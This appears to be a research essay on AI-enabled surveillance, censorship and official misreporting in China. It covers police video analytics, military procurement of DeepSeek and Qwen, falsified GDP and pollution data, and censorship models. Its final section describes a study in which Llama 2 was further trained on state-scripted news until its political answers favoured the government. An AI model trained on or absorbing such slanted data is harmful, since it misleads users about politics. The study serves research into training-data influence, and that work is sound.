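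Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, budgeted 900,000 renminbi (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour and triggers alerts. Police in the city of Datong wanted Hikvision cameras that recognise a person's gender, posture and clothing. With Hikvision's latest products, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage, whereas the older system required a picture. Suppliers also train the new systems to raise alerts about erratic driving, growing crowds, unauthorised entry and people lingering by bridges, who may be suicidal.

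Text search of video footage may matter more for political control than the alerts, because police can look for an activity without knowing who took part. The White Paper protesters of 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to filter. But an officer could in principle search a city's footage for people holding blank sheets, then use face recognition to identify them. Olcott does not report any such search.

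The upgrade has been cheap so far. Budgets in the 12 tenders that Olcott reviewed ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million renminbi per district. Analysts put the cost of the first generation of equipment at 300 billion renminbi, ten times what the upgrade would cost if each of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts spent 10 million. Some authorities keep their old cameras and replace only the servers between the cameras and the data centre with "AI PCs" that can analyse the video. A Hikvision salesperson said that new cameras could cost up to three times as much as older equipment, and some local governments have already fallen behind on payments for existing contracts. Money therefore affects how fast places upgrade even under the same regime and the same orders from Beijing, as those who doubt the importance of regime type would expect.

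### Emergency calls, reports and sales pitches

Police also have a great deal of speech and text to process. *China's security state sells an AI dream*, a 2025 New York Times report by Wang, describes a Beijing conference where companies pitched their products to police. A manager at iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, said its software could log and analyse emergency calls and infer whether a caller was describing a crime in a roundabout way, which a keyword filter cannot do. Wang found it hard to tell how many of the products worked.

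One exhibitor, the state-owned company SDIC Intelligence, had won contracts. The city of Dongguan agreed to pay it $2 million for a system that profiles mobile phone users by their movements, deliveries and contact books. A county in the southwest bought a $200,000 platform that analyses the places people visit often and their patterns of activity. These are the kinds of phone data that Chen and Zhan's respondents disliked most.

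Police are also testing open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that officers use them to combine case data, write incident reports and get advice in the field. It adds that most of these uses are still pilots and that police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents. This is plausible, but the paper cites a 2024 book for it, published before DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025.

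Companies claim much more at trade fairs. At a Beijing fair in June 2026, the company Tiandy showed a camera that estimates the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people in about ten seconds (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). Tiandy says the results are more than 90 percent accurate, but that figure means little unless we know how large an error still counts as accurate. Tiandy also offers to flag officers who leave a detainee unattended or question a suspect alone, which would let police chiefs monitor their own staff.

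Even products that work badly may deter people, an effect called the "panopticon bluff". Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance does not need to be very accurate as long as people believe they are being watched.

### From footage to an alert

Designs differ, but a typical system starts with a chip in the camera, or a server nearby, that picks out people and objects in the video. A vision model then turns each frame into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Engineers train the model on captioned pictures until a picture and a sentence that describes it produce similar vectors. When an officer types a description, the software turns it into a vector $q$ and compares it with the vector $f$ of each stored frame:

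$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot f}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert f \rVert}$$

The closer the result is to 1, the better the match, and the officer sees the best matches first.

To produce alerts, the software makes such comparisons continuously, without waiting for a question. Police or the vendor choose in advance what it looks for, such as a crowd of more than 30 people or someone who stays on a bridge for ten minutes. If a clip's score passes a threshold, the control room receives the clip with its time and place, perhaps with a sentence from a language model describing what is happening. Processing the video on site shortens the delay because not all of it has to be sent to a data centre.

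People therefore decide what counts as suspicious and how sensitive the system should be, and an operator usually decides whether to send a patrol. Police in Hong Kong, who turned on face recognition across their SmartView camera network in November 2026, say that officers review everything the system flags (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). This is the force's own account, and it does not cover mainland China, where the reviewer need not be independent of the police. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) examines a 2018 Chinese police handbook with screenshots of a system in Hunan province. Officers there could apparently look up a person's hotel stays, journeys and phone contacts with a login and no court order.

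Careful review also takes time. If each of Yaodu's 175 cameras produced one false alarm a day, and each alarm took an operator five minutes to check, the work would take about 15 hours a day, or two full-time jobs. With one false alarm per camera every hour, the town would need 44 people on eight-hour shifts. Without that staff, it would have to raise the alarm threshold or leave some alarms unchecked. Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, instead expects officers to click "confirm" without much thought because the system was right before.

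Operators also can't correct an alert that they never receive. Weber describes City Brain, a system that Alibaba installed in Hangzhou in 2016, which can alert police to a protest and suggest responses. If the protest is too small, it might send no alert, in which case whoever set the threshold has already decided not to alert them. Some products act without an operator. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a robot dog, shown at a police fair in Jiangsu, that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. Its maker, Nexwise, has sold such robots to 30 Chinese cities, but a demonstration at a fair does not establish how police use them on the street.

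None of this technology is specific to autocracies. Weber notes that Lenovo runs software in Barcelona that lets police and city staff search and summarise video.

### What the armed forces request

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have done the most systematic work on military purchases. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to combine data from satellites, drones and sonar, to find and track targets, and to advise commanders. It considers such advice especially useful because it regards its officer corps as weak. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None was for a major weapons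 system.

Some of the requests concerned China's own population. The PLA sought portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet and forecasts of social unrest based on news, social media and business data. The original documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually, so its findings are hard to check.

Later notices name particular commercial models. In an October 2025 review of papers, patents and procurement records, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several notices in detail. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) covers others from a report by two US House committees.

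| Date | What the PLA requested | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range in Anhui with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek, Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
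| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access (request for comments) | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

Much of this is office work that any large organisation might give to a language model. The cyber range and the command system are more clearly military, but the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They cite another cyber range notice, dated 10 July, which repeats two phrases from the Anhui notice of March 2025 and could be for a later stage of the same project. If so, counting notices would overstate the number of systems. The committees are also advocates on this issue. In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese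 models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid to remove (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)).

Open-weight models suit the PLA because it can run them on isolated networks without the developer's help or knowledge. Chinese military researchers have also trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), which reviewed more than 80 papers and patents.

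### Private suppliers

Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts they examined for DeepSeek-based military tools, and suggest that state-owned enterprises are slower to adapt. A broader study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the PLA. Close to three-quarters of them reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, or about three each, and their total was higher than that of either of the other two categories in the study. CSET still concludes that state-owned enterprises lead in this market, so the number of contracts probably understates their role.

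Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees, won one of the biggest contracts in Cheung and Lau's sample. In February 2026, the PLA banned it from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents. Such violations are common in military procurement, according to *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026). Suppliers mislead the Chinese state, as do its own officials, although in this case the PLA found out.

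### Doubts within the military

Chinese military researchers have published conflicting views on DeepSeek. Its supporters include researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute. They value it because it needs less computing power and can run on Huawei's chips, but they also want the PLA to verify its claimed benefits and keep humans in charge.

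Cheung and Lau report that researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy are more sceptical and consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones and other autonomous platforms. The researchers describe the V3 model as more compact, but say it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size, so the comparison may involve reduced versions. Evaluators at defence research institutes found that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, but they said the tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions. Others worry that enemies could manipulate a model whose weights anyone can study.

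Military researchers can evidently publish criticisms like these of a technology that the leadership favours, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that autocracies mislead themselves. But these criticisms are technical, and it is safer to say that a model responds too slowly than to say that its answers match what commanders want to hear.

The most striking claim of success is poorly supported. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison also assumes that planners would assess a scenario every 17 seconds, which no staff could do properly. The researchers measured speed, but a commander also needs to know whether the assessments were right.

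### Data that would measure the effects

No published study appears to have measured how these systems affect protest or military performance. For policing, the most important missing data are the dates when each district turned on its system, which contracts do not show. With those dates, researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare districts that upgraded early with those that upgraded late.

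They would also need protest counts that do not depend on Chinese social media. The censorship campaign of February 2026 came in the middle of the upgrade and may have hidden more protests in some cities than in others. Payment problems also complicate the comparison, because a city too poor to upgrade may have more unpaid workers, who account for many of the recorded protests.

The server replacements improve what the police can do, but the public can't see them, so at first they should not make anyone more afraid. If protest fell after a city replaced only its servers, earlier police intervention would be a more likely explanation than fear. Logs of alerts would help to test this if they recorded how many alerts operators dismissed, how long each review took and whether a patrol arrived before or after a crowd had formed.

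To test a language model in the armed forces, researchers could randomly assign command staffs in an exercise to work with or without it. Umpires who did not know which staffs had the model would score each staff's decisions for accuracy as well as speed. The scenarios should include decoys, jammed communications and cases in which the correct advice is to call off an attack that the commander wants. The PLA could run such trials, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

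## False reporting by officials and what automation changes

A language model that summarises reports for a ruler depends on what officials put in them. Those who think autocracies mislead themselves expect officials to falsify figures that affect their careers. Testing this requires measurements that officials don't control, such as satellite estimates of economic growth and air pollution.

### Growth figures and night-time lights

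Places usually get brighter at night as their economies grow, and a government can falsify its GDP more easily than it can change what a satellite records. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this to compare democracies with autocracies. Suppose that true growth is $\beta$ times the growth in lights, $\ell$, that democracies report it honestly and that autocracies exaggerate it by a share $\sigma$. Reported growth is then

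$$g_{\text{dem}} = \beta\,\ell \qquad\qquad g_{\text{aut}} = (1+\sigma)\,\beta\,\ell$$

Autocracies should therefore report more growth for the same increase in light. If $\beta$ is 0.3 and lights become 10 percent brighter, an honest government reports 3 percent growth, while one that exaggerates growth by 35 percent reports about 4 percent.

Martinez estimates that $\sigma$ is about 35 percent, using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. An autocracy that really grew by 2 percent a year would typically report 2.7 percent, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of his paper. After twenty years, its economy would look about 15 percent larger than it was.

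The main objection is that the relationship between night-time lights and GDP may differ between countries even if officials report GDP honestly. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) found that the relationship depends on the size of the area, the period and the satellite. In China and Indonesia, the same growth in lights goes with more GDP growth in metropolitan areas than elsewhere. In the United States, lights have been dimming while GDP grows. If more of autocracies' growth happens in booming cities, they could appear to exaggerate their GDP growth even when their figures are accurate.

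Martinez controls for economic structure and level of development, among other things, and compares whole countries, so differences in the size of the area matter less. The gap also widens when governments have more reason to exaggerate. In an early draft, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), it was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. A difference in street lighting would not explain that pattern.

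The satellite data are a harder problem to fix. *Lost in Translation?* (2025), a review of how economists use them, explains that the older satellites drifted in their orbits and could not measure the brightness of the brightest city centres. Gibson and colleagues show that measurement errors in these data make the estimated link between lights and GDP too weak. If this weakening were greater in rich democracies than in poorer autocracies, $\beta$ would be estimated too low for the democracies, and autocracies would seem to exaggerate more than they do. Controlling for development should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all.

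Democracies are not entirely honest about growth either. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, a 2019 CESifo working paper, applied the same kind of test to democracies and found that overstating growth by around 1 percent preceded a gain of 0.5 percent in voters' support for the incumbent. Martinez's 35 percent is exaggeration relative to democracies, so the full figure would be higher if democracies exaggerate too.

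### Whether rulers believe the figures

False GDP figures do not prove that anyone has deceived the ruler, because a national government may know the real numbers and have its own reasons to lie, such as elections and foreign aid. Some senior officials at least know which numbers to distrust. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later China's premier, described GDP figures as "for reference only" and said he relied on indicators such as electricity use.

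Evidence on local governments comes closer to testing whether subordinates mislead their superiors. Until 2020, Chinese local governments calculated their own GDP, and growth helped decide their leaders' promotions. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared the GDP growth reported by 292 cities with night-time lights from 2011 to 2019. The cities overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points on average. A second benchmark, based on Beijing's own calculation of national GDP, gave the same average overstatement. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had falsified fiscal data for years.

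Beijing compiled separate national accounts, so it could detect exaggeration in the total. But a national total doesn't show which cities lied or by how much, and a ruler needs to know that to promote the right people or send help to the right place. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024), a cross-country study using the same kind of lights data, associates decentralisation with more manipulation and democracy with less. That fits the idea that some of the lying starts below the national government, although it could also reflect other differences between centralised and decentralised states.

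Wang and colleagues also tested whether citizens can keep local officials honest. They measured civic engagement by the number of lawsuits against the government and comments on official message boards per resident. After the government began publishing economic news on WeChat, exaggeration fell by about 1.3 percentage points in cities with engagement one standard deviation above average and rose by about 0.35 points in cities one standard deviation below. Posts with specific economic data were associated with less exaggeration, and promotional posts with more.

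The size of these effects is doubtful. For the average city, the simple estimate is a fall of 0.49 points, but the instrumental-variable estimate is a fall of 3.0 points, which is larger than the average exaggeration itself. If the direction is right, public criticism can correct official figures even in an autocracy, and a government that discourages complaints loses some of that benefit.

### Automatic pollution monitors

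The best evidence that technology can make officials' reports more accurate comes from China's air-pollution monitors. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official ones, and many residents came to doubt the official figures. At the time, local environmental bureaus collected the data and sent them to the central government without validation. The bureaus could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number, and their superiors judged them partly on the figures they reported.

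From 2012, cities switched to a system that sent readings to Beijing and to public websites in real time. Software compared readings from nearby stations and raised an alert if they differed. The instruments for measuring PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the exact date each of 654 stations in 123 cities switched to measure how much pollution officials had been hiding.

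The study uses regression discontinuity, which compares readings just before and just after a cut-off, in this case the day a computer began transmitting the data automatically. This change should not affect actual pollution, so a jump in the reported figure suggests that earlier reports were false.

| Measure | Change at automation |
|---|---|
| Reported PM10, all cities | +35 micrograms per cubic metre |
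| Reported PM10, first wave of cities | +28 |
| Reported PM10, second wave of cities | +65 |
| Reported PM10, cities that switched on the official deadline | +57 |
| Reported nitrogen dioxide | +6% |
| Reported sulphur dioxide | No clear change |
| Haze measured by satellite | No change |

The jump of 35 micrograms is 35 percent of the average level after automation, and reported levels stayed higher over the following year. Satellite measurements did not jump, which is the most important check because it rules out a sudden worsening of the air. Readings from American consulates did not jump either. The result for cities that switched on the deadline matters because other cities could choose their date, and might have picked a season when falling pollution would hide the correction.

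The pattern across pollutants also points to deliberate falsification. More than 90 percent of the time, PM10 determined the index that Beijing used to judge local governments, so officials gained little by falsifying figures for the other two pollutants. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the jump separately for 74 cities without long gaps in their data. It was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities and statistically significant in 33 of them. In 12 cities it exceeded 75 micrograms. Officials in poorer and more polluted cities hid more pollution. Because underreporting varied between cities, Beijing could not have corrected for it by adding a third to every city's figure without punishing those that reported honestly.

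When the government automated monitoring, it also published the readings, told the public more about air pollution and required stations to record more hours each day. Greenstone and colleagues found that the stricter recording rules could not alone have produced the jump. But the reform worked where the central government wanted accurate figures and was willing to let the public see them. It might be less interested in publishing automated counts of protests.

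### How officials got around the sensors

Local bureaus still operated the stations after automation, and some physically tampered with them. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. Others sprayed water near the sensors. In 2016 the environment ministry therefore put six private firms in charge of the stations and paid them itself, so they would not depend on local governments.

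Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform, cities began giving other work to the firms that ran their pollution monitors. Among pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5 percent before the reform. That chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm running a city's monitors than for the other five firms. This happened only where the city's party secretary was 57 or younger and so still eligible for promotion. After a city signed a contract with the firm running its monitors, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, while satellite readings stayed flat. Penalties for air pollution also became rarer for factories within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station than for those further away.

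Lin Yang, an economist who discussed the study at a conference, doubts that these contracts are necessarily bribes. A city may hire the firm that already runs its national stations because that is convenient or cheap. She also points out in her *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026) that the satellite data are too coarse to distinguish tampering from moving pollution a few kilometres away from a station. Tampering certainly occurred in some places. In a 2018 case in Linfen, Shanxi province, officials and staff of a monitoring firm blocked air inlets and blew air at sensors with electric fans, which cut readings by 30 to 50 percent. The authorities detained 16 people.

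Fisman and colleagues calculate that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the more polluted cities that signed these contracts. The calculation is rough, so it is weak evidence that automation failed. It divides an estimated loss of 0.56 micrograms by an estimated gain of 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, and that gain comes from a study of real-time monitoring, not of the switch to private firms. The loss is also in air quality, not in the accuracy of the reports. To judge accuracy, it is better to compare the 35 percent jump at automation with the later fall of 3.3 to 5 percent. Even if the whole fall was false, officials regained only a small part of their earlier ability to distort the data. They also had to give firms contracts in return, and risked prison if they tampered with the equipment.

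Democracy does not remove the temptation to falsify a measurement that has consequences for the person reporting it. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American air monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors where officials seemed to skip measurements strategically on days when they expected bad air. Democracy may make such distortions more likely to be exposed, but these studies do not compare how long they last in democracies and autocracies.

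### Health codes and threshold whiplash

China's pandemic health codes show what can happen when officials control an automated system's output. The codes rated a person's estimated infection risk green, yellow or red, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that the authorities set the system to be highly sensitive, so it also gave red codes to people who posed no risk, often without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

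In 2022, depositors at rural banks in Henan province tried to recover their savings after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned some depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. A more accurate model of infection would not have prevented this, because the officials were deliberately using a health measure to block a protest. Doing so also served their careers, since Beijing judges them on preventing unrest. Anyone who saw only the health data would have thought that more people were at risk of infection.

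Anastasopoulos and Lian describe what they call "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls around politically sensitive moments, provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens them. They attribute this to the calibration dilemma. Their main example is Beijing's sudden relaxation of pandemic rules after the White Paper protests of 2022, when official messages changed from a "people's war" against the virus to reassurance and self-care.

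The reversal is weaker evidence for a general cycle than the name suggests. It was a single episode with several causes, including economic strain. Most of the anger was about the lockdowns, which a government could have imposed without software. Still, although the codes had tracked people's movements for years, their discontent became impossible to ignore only when crowds protested in the streets. The system recorded where people could go and whether they complied, but not what they thought of the government.

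### What automation can and cannot verify

Automated monitors worked for air pollution because pollution levels don't depend on what officials report, and because satellites and foreign consulates provided independent checks. Electricity use and freight are similar. A ruler who receives such data directly can bypass the people whose careers depend on the figures, as long as those people don't control the sensors or the firm that maintains them.

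No comparable instrument exists for loyalty. A camera that counts a crowd and sends the number straight to the capital would make it harder for a local official to hide a protest, but it would miss the people who agreed with the protesters and stayed at home. Automated analysis of files on citizens' political views still depends on what frightened people were willing to say and what officials chose to record.

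Threat scores are especially easy to distort because officials can gain by moving them in either direction. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate the number of threats when leaders demand vigilance. Acting on a score also doesn't reveal whether it was right. If police detain someone whom software has rated as likely to protest, nobody learns whether he would have done so. A pollution forecast, by contrast, can be checked against the next day's air quality readings.

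Rewarding officials for sensor readings can give a government a false picture even when the readings are accurate. In 2003 China began using readings from several hundred water-monitoring stations to help decide local officials' promotions. *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, from the University of Chicago, reports that because a station detects only pollution from upstream, officials tightened the rules for factories just upstream and neglected those downstream. Accurate readings could therefore make the river as a whole look cleaner than it was. More stations would reduce this problem for rivers, but it is unclear how sensors could measure political support.

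### Language models in government reports

Language models could let governments bypass officials, or help officials write more convincing reports. China's government wants to use them in ways that could do both. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the country's economic planning agency, encourage government offices to use models to draft documents, sort calls from the public and assess whether policies have worked.

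Using a model to draft a county's annual report does not verify the county's figures. It may make false figures harder to spot, because a superior can no longer treat a careful, detailed report as a sign of careful work. A model that reads citizens' complaints before local officials can edit them is closer to an automatic pollution monitor. The guidelines envisage assessing policies partly from public feedback, though that feedback will be incomplete where people are afraid to complain.

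The guidelines acknowledge some of these risks. They warn against "digital formalism", which includes forcing staff to use ineffective systems and collecting the same data repeatedly. They require measures against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and limit models to a supporting role. They also tell counties to use higher-level governments' models instead of building their own. This would make it harder for a county to adjust a model to its own advantage, but the county could still enter false figures. A mistake in a shared model would also affect every office that uses it.

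These instructions do not show how officials use the models or whether reports have become more accurate. Researchers could test the reports' accuracy with the method that exposed the pollution data. If provinces introduce shared models at different times, researchers could check whether the gap between reported figures and satellite measurements narrows after each introduction. The gap should narrow if the models make reporting more honest and stay the same if they only improve the prose.

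## Experiments and audits on AI trained under censorship

Rulers get bad data from officials who falsify reports and from citizens who keep their opinions to themselves. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) point out that censorship and self-censorship remove the examples a state's AI would need to recognise dissent. They also note that companies in democracies build AI with text from censored countries, and that autocracies can use text from free countries to build better tools of repression.

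### What goes missing

Software that censors posts learns from examples already labelled as harmless or sensitive. Suppose that people would write $N$ posts if nobody were afraid, that a share $a$ of these would express a certain kind of dissent, and that fear keeps people from writing a share $s$ of the dissenting ones. The number of examples left to learn from is

$$n = a\,(1-s)\,N$$

If $a$ is 2 percent, a million posts from a country without fear contain 20,000 examples. If $s$ is 99 percent, only 200 remain. Collecting ten times as many posts raises that to 2,000, but they come from unusually brave or careless people, who may not write the way the frightened majority would if it spoke up. If $s$ is 100 percent, collecting more posts doesn't help.

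Posts that people never write are a bigger problem for the censor than posts that a platform deletes, because the platform can keep copies of deleted posts and train its software on them. However, deletion affects anyone who trains a model on the public web, including the Chinese companies that build general-purpose models.

Censorship is likely to affect what a model learns about some subjects more than others. Drawing on research about Chinese censorship, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that information threatens an autocracy less by criticising the government and mainly by showing citizens what others know and are likely to do, which makes collective action possible. If so, a model's Chinese training text will contain many complaints about local officials but few calls to march on their offices.

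Governments also add their own text. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has more than 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million (Yang, 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a developer who wants a lot of Chinese text has to take most of it from a censored internet.

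### Yang's censorship experiment

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (an earlier version used the phrase "Digital Dictator's Dilemma"), Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, tested how past censorship and repression affect the accuracy of AI censorship. Farrell recounts on Crooked Timber that Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. This let him approximate real censors' methods and compare the AI's accuracy under different levels of past censorship and repression.

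Accuracy fell as repression rose, and it fell more in crises, when people say things they had previously kept to themselves. Neither Yang's abstracts nor Farrell's account gives the size of the drop, which makes the result hard to interpret. On a platform with 100,000 sensitive posts a day, software that catches 95 percent of them misses 5,000. At 90 percent it would miss 10,000, which human reviewers might still handle. At 60 percent it would miss 40,000.

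A crisis makes the problem worse because more of the sensitive posts express kinds of dissent the software has rarely seen. In an invented example, the software catches 95 percent of familiar kinds of dissent but only 30 percent of unfamiliar kinds. If unfamiliar posts are 1 percent of sensitive posts in quiet times, it catches about 94 percent overall. If they rise to 40 percent in a crisis, the same software catches 69 percent.

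Yang also tried to improve accuracy by adding more data from the censored platform, but the gain was negligible. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved accuracy significantly, because those posts contained the political language that people avoid on Weibo. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments have a hidden dependency on freer countries for information that their own citizens won't produce.

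The experiment probably understates the drop, because Yang's sensitivity scores came from a company's model, which presumably learned from censored data itself. If that model misses some kind of dissent, the experiment will tend to miss it too. Yang also had these results by mid-2023, when Chinese language models were still fairly weak. A large language model is trained on text about strikes, riots and revolutions in many countries and can follow a written description of what to look for, so it may need far fewer local examples than older software. The paper is forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*, according to Purdue University.

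Even a large drop might not endanger the regime. A reader of Farrell's post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without very good data on public opinion, relying on local officials and informants. The model by Gehlbach and colleagues partly supports this objection, because in it a ruler who knows little can still survive if he can mobilise easily. But a government that replaced those informants with AI would lose the protection they gave it.

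### How censors adapt

A leaked dataset suggests that Chinese censors are already moving to language models. The 300-gigabyte dataset contains 133,000 pieces of content and prompts that tell a model how to classify and rank sensitive material, mainly on public opinion, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, examined it for TechCrunch and considered it "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. He expects such a model to be more efficient than keyword filters and manual review, and to draw finer distinctions. China's embassy in Washington responded that it opposes "groundless attacks and slanders".

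The dataset partly answers Yang. It contains the examples that an ordinary sample of the Chinese internet would lack, and a language model can apply the accompanying instructions to wording it hasn't seen before. The leak shows how censors planned to train or instruct a model, but not how many posts the model catches, and the dataset can't include what people will say in the next crisis.

Private companies do much of this work. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that the Chinese Communist Party has created market-based mechanisms to encourage companies to innovate in AI-enabled censorship. If they compete on accuracy, some will presumably look for foreign data.

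Nathan Law (2026) reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, photos and videos in real time, and that it can block material before anyone sees it. The AI has more trouble with the homophones, puns and cultural references that users invent to get around it, so human reviewers decide ambiguous cases after the initial scan. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and is open about wanting the censors to fail.

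His main example dates from September 2025, when a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion spiked on Chinese platforms before officials suppressed it. One WeChat user joked to a colleague about "immortality". The message stayed visible on his computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. The incident shows that censorship reaches into private conversations, but a keyword filter could have blocked the message once someone had added the word to a list.

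The initial spike is more informative. Law's claim that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read" is too strong for a language model, but there is still a delay between the first unexpected post and the first effective block. That delay hardly matters for a joke about immortality, though during a protest a few hours might be enough for people to agree on a time and place.

Law and Farrell differ on how much foreign data helps. Farrell emphasises that Twitter posts made Yang's model significantly more accurate, while Law writes that in academic simulations such data did not offset the bias in domestic data. Both can be true, because foreign posts could improve accuracy without fully offsetting the bias. People in China use slang and coded expressions that rarely appear abroad. Law therefore advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't collect examples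 of coded speech, but if Yang is right, plain posts also help the censors.

It is unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. Part of that cost will remain as long as people have to check what the software flags. Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, says in the conversation with Truex that AI also produces much more text for governments to sort through, so she doesn't know whether it makes their work easier overall.

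### State media in American models

State media can also influence AI that the state neither builds nor regulates. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence. They started from 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

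They first looked for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset of web pages for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the documents containing the state's wording.

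OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and asked them to continue. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models had very probably seen the state media material in training.

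For the third study, the researchers changed a model's training themselves. They took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were friendlier to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers friendlier, but less so. After 64,000 documents, the copies differed in how they answered whether China is an autocracy:

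| Additional training | Answer in Chinese (summarised) |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

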